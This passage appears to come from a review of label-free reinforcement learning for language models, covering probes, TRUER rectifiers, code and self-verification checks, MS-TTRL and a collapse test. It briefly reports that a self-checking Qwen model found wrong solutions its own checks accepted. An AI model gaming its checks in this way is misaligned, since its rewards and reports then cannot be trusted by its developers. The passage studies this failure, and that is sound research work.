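Canavan and colleagues therefore tried using labels from an easier task, comparing two numbers. In one method, they trained a probe on the labeled comparisons and the unlabeled target task together, using the CCS loss for the target task. In another, they took up to 256 probes, pointing in random directions or along the main directions of variation, and gave more weight to those that did well on the comparisons. A probe that scored 0.9 on the comparisons got about 55 times the weight of one that scored 0.5. They also tried combining the probes without labels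 by reversing any that disagreed with the rest on more than half of the examples.

These methods resisted some distractions better than the older ones, but none was reliable across the stress tests. This is probably because an easy task can rule out a misleading feature only if that feature also leads to wrong answers on the easy task. For example, whether 61 is larger than 72 has nothing to do with political leaning, so number comparisons cannot show that a probe responds to politics.

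Shen and colleagues use labels from the same kind of task to correct the majority vote. Their method, TRUER, trains a second model, called a rectifier, to judge solutions to labeled questions. The training emphasizes wrong answers that won the vote and right answers that lost it. The rectifier then stays fixed while the main model trains on new questions without labels:

1. The rectifier scores a solution that ends in the majority answer from 0 to 9. If the score is 5 or more, that answer becomes the pseudo-label.
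2. If the score is lower, the rectifier checks the second most common answer in the same way.
3. If it accepts neither, no response to that question earns a reward.

In one of their examples, 18 of 32 responses share a wrong answer, 10 are right, and the other four give different wrong answers. Under majority voting, the 18 wrong responses get an advantage of +0.88 and the correct ones get −1.13. If the rectifier rejects the majority answer and accepts the second most common one, the correct responses get +1.48 and the rest get −0.67.

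TRUER did better than majority-vote training in all nine combinations of model, rectifier and benchmark. For Qwen3-1.7B on AMC 2023, a rectifier of the same size raised accuracy by one point, while a 4-billion-parameter rectifier raised it by 3.3, so part of the benefit comes from using a stronger model. Both rectifiers prevented the loss of correct answers described earlier. With 32 attempts per question, the TRUER-trained models found a correct answer to 92.5% of the questions, compared with 77.5% after majority-vote training.

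The rectifier helps partly because it gives a second opinion and partly because it was trained on labeled questions. On one set of responses, it accepted 52% of the wrong answers before this training and 18% afterwards. Its remaining mistakes can still mislead the model, particularly if they follow a pattern. The labeled and new questions in the tests were all about mathematics, so the tests don't show whether a rectifier would help in a subject without labels.

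### Checks outside the model

A program that runs code or verifies arithmetic is not affected by the model's misconceptions. He et al. add that such a check stays equally reliable as the model improves. But the check covers only what it tests. Code can pass every test and still fail on another input, and software that verifies a formal proof cannot check whether the formal statement matches the meaning of the original question.

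Without trusted tests, running code shows only whether programs agree. Liu ran programs by different models on the same inputs and compared their outputs. When all the programs agreed, they passed the benchmark's hidden tests 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% when they did not all agree. Agreement is useful evidence, but programs based on the same misreading of the task would also agree.

Some tasks are easier to check than to solve, so a model may be able to check its own answers. He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Making 34 from 3, 7, 8 and 25 requires searching through many combinations, but checking that $7 \times 8 - 25 + 3 = 34$ takes three small calculations. The model wrote a solution, judged in a separate step whether it was correct, and received that judgment as its reward.

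This led to higher accuracy than rewarding the model's confidence, for both a 1.7-billion and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The share of correct rewards fell around step 200, apparently because the model had found solutions that its checks wrongly accepted. The share then recovered and stayed above 50%, while true performance kept rising. Success also depended on how well the model followed instructions. The base version of the smaller model learned with only one of two checking prompts, but the instruction-tuned version learned with both. Its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

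He and colleagues present this as an external reward, but the model did the checking itself, so its checks can contain the same errors as its answers. A short program would have checked the arithmetic perfectly. The experiment is stronger evidence that self-training can work when answers are easy to check than that models can check any question they can answer.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MS-TTRL*, apply self-verification to problems with several valid solutions. Majority voting does harm on these problems even when the winning solution is correct, because it rewards only that one. Their model checks each distinct solution several times by working out what would follow if it were right. Solutions that usually pass earn a reward, with rarer ones earning more. Doubtful solutions earn a partial reward and are checked again later.

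On a task of reconstructing three-dimensional structures, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model found 57% of the valid solutions after this training, compared with 9% after majority-vote training and 55% with a method that used gold labels. On a mathematics benchmark, the model found 44% of the solutions after this training, ten percentage points more than after majority-vote training but fewer than the untrained model found.

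Self-verification helps least with the errors that voting also cannot correct. If a model has learned a medical myth, there is no small calculation that would expose it, and the model will probably label the myth correct when asked to check it.

### A test of how soon training collapses

He and colleagues also propose a way to tell whether a model's starting beliefs, its prior, suit reinforcement learning. They train the model with majority-vote reward until it collapses. The point of failure, which they call the Model Collapse Step, is the first training step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match those that gold labels would have given. This threshold is strict because wrong responses outside the majority correctly earn nothing, so they count as matches. The match rate falls below 1% only when nearly every response either gives a wrong majority answer or is correct but outvoted.

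Among seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later improved more from ordinary training on gold labels. The collapse step predicted this improvement at least as well as the gap between pass@256 and pass@1 did, and unlike that gap, it cannot be inflated by lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, measuring the collapse step took 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training on gold labels.

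In that faster test, three models collapsed between steps 14 and 22, and the other four between steps 112 and 195. With only seven models in two distant groups, the test may separate weak candidates from strong ones but may not rank similar models well.

The training in this test needs no labels, but comparing its rewards with those from gold labels does, although He and colleagues describe the test as label-free. A developer without labels could look instead for a sudden rise in reward or for the same answer to every question, but He and colleagues did not test these substitutes. The Model Collapse Step also describes a model's behavior across a whole training set, so it cannot show whether any particular answer is right. A model that trains stably for a long time may still repeat a misconception every time someone asks about it.

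### Which check fits which failure

| Failure | Check that could reveal it | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer narrowly wins the vote | Confidence and similarity of the reasoning | Only the model's own samples |
| A model repeats a mistake that others don't make | A panel of other models | Models with different errors |
| Models share a popular misconception | Trusted labels or outside evidence | Someone who can establish the answer |
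| Labels follow a feature other than truth | Labeled cases in which the feature and the truth disagree | Gold labels from the task itself |
| Training removes correct minority answers | pass@k before and after training | Gold labels |
| The model gives every question the same answer | A comparison of answers across questions | Only the model's own samples |
| An error in arithmetic or code | Running the calculation or the program | A reliable checker or good tests |
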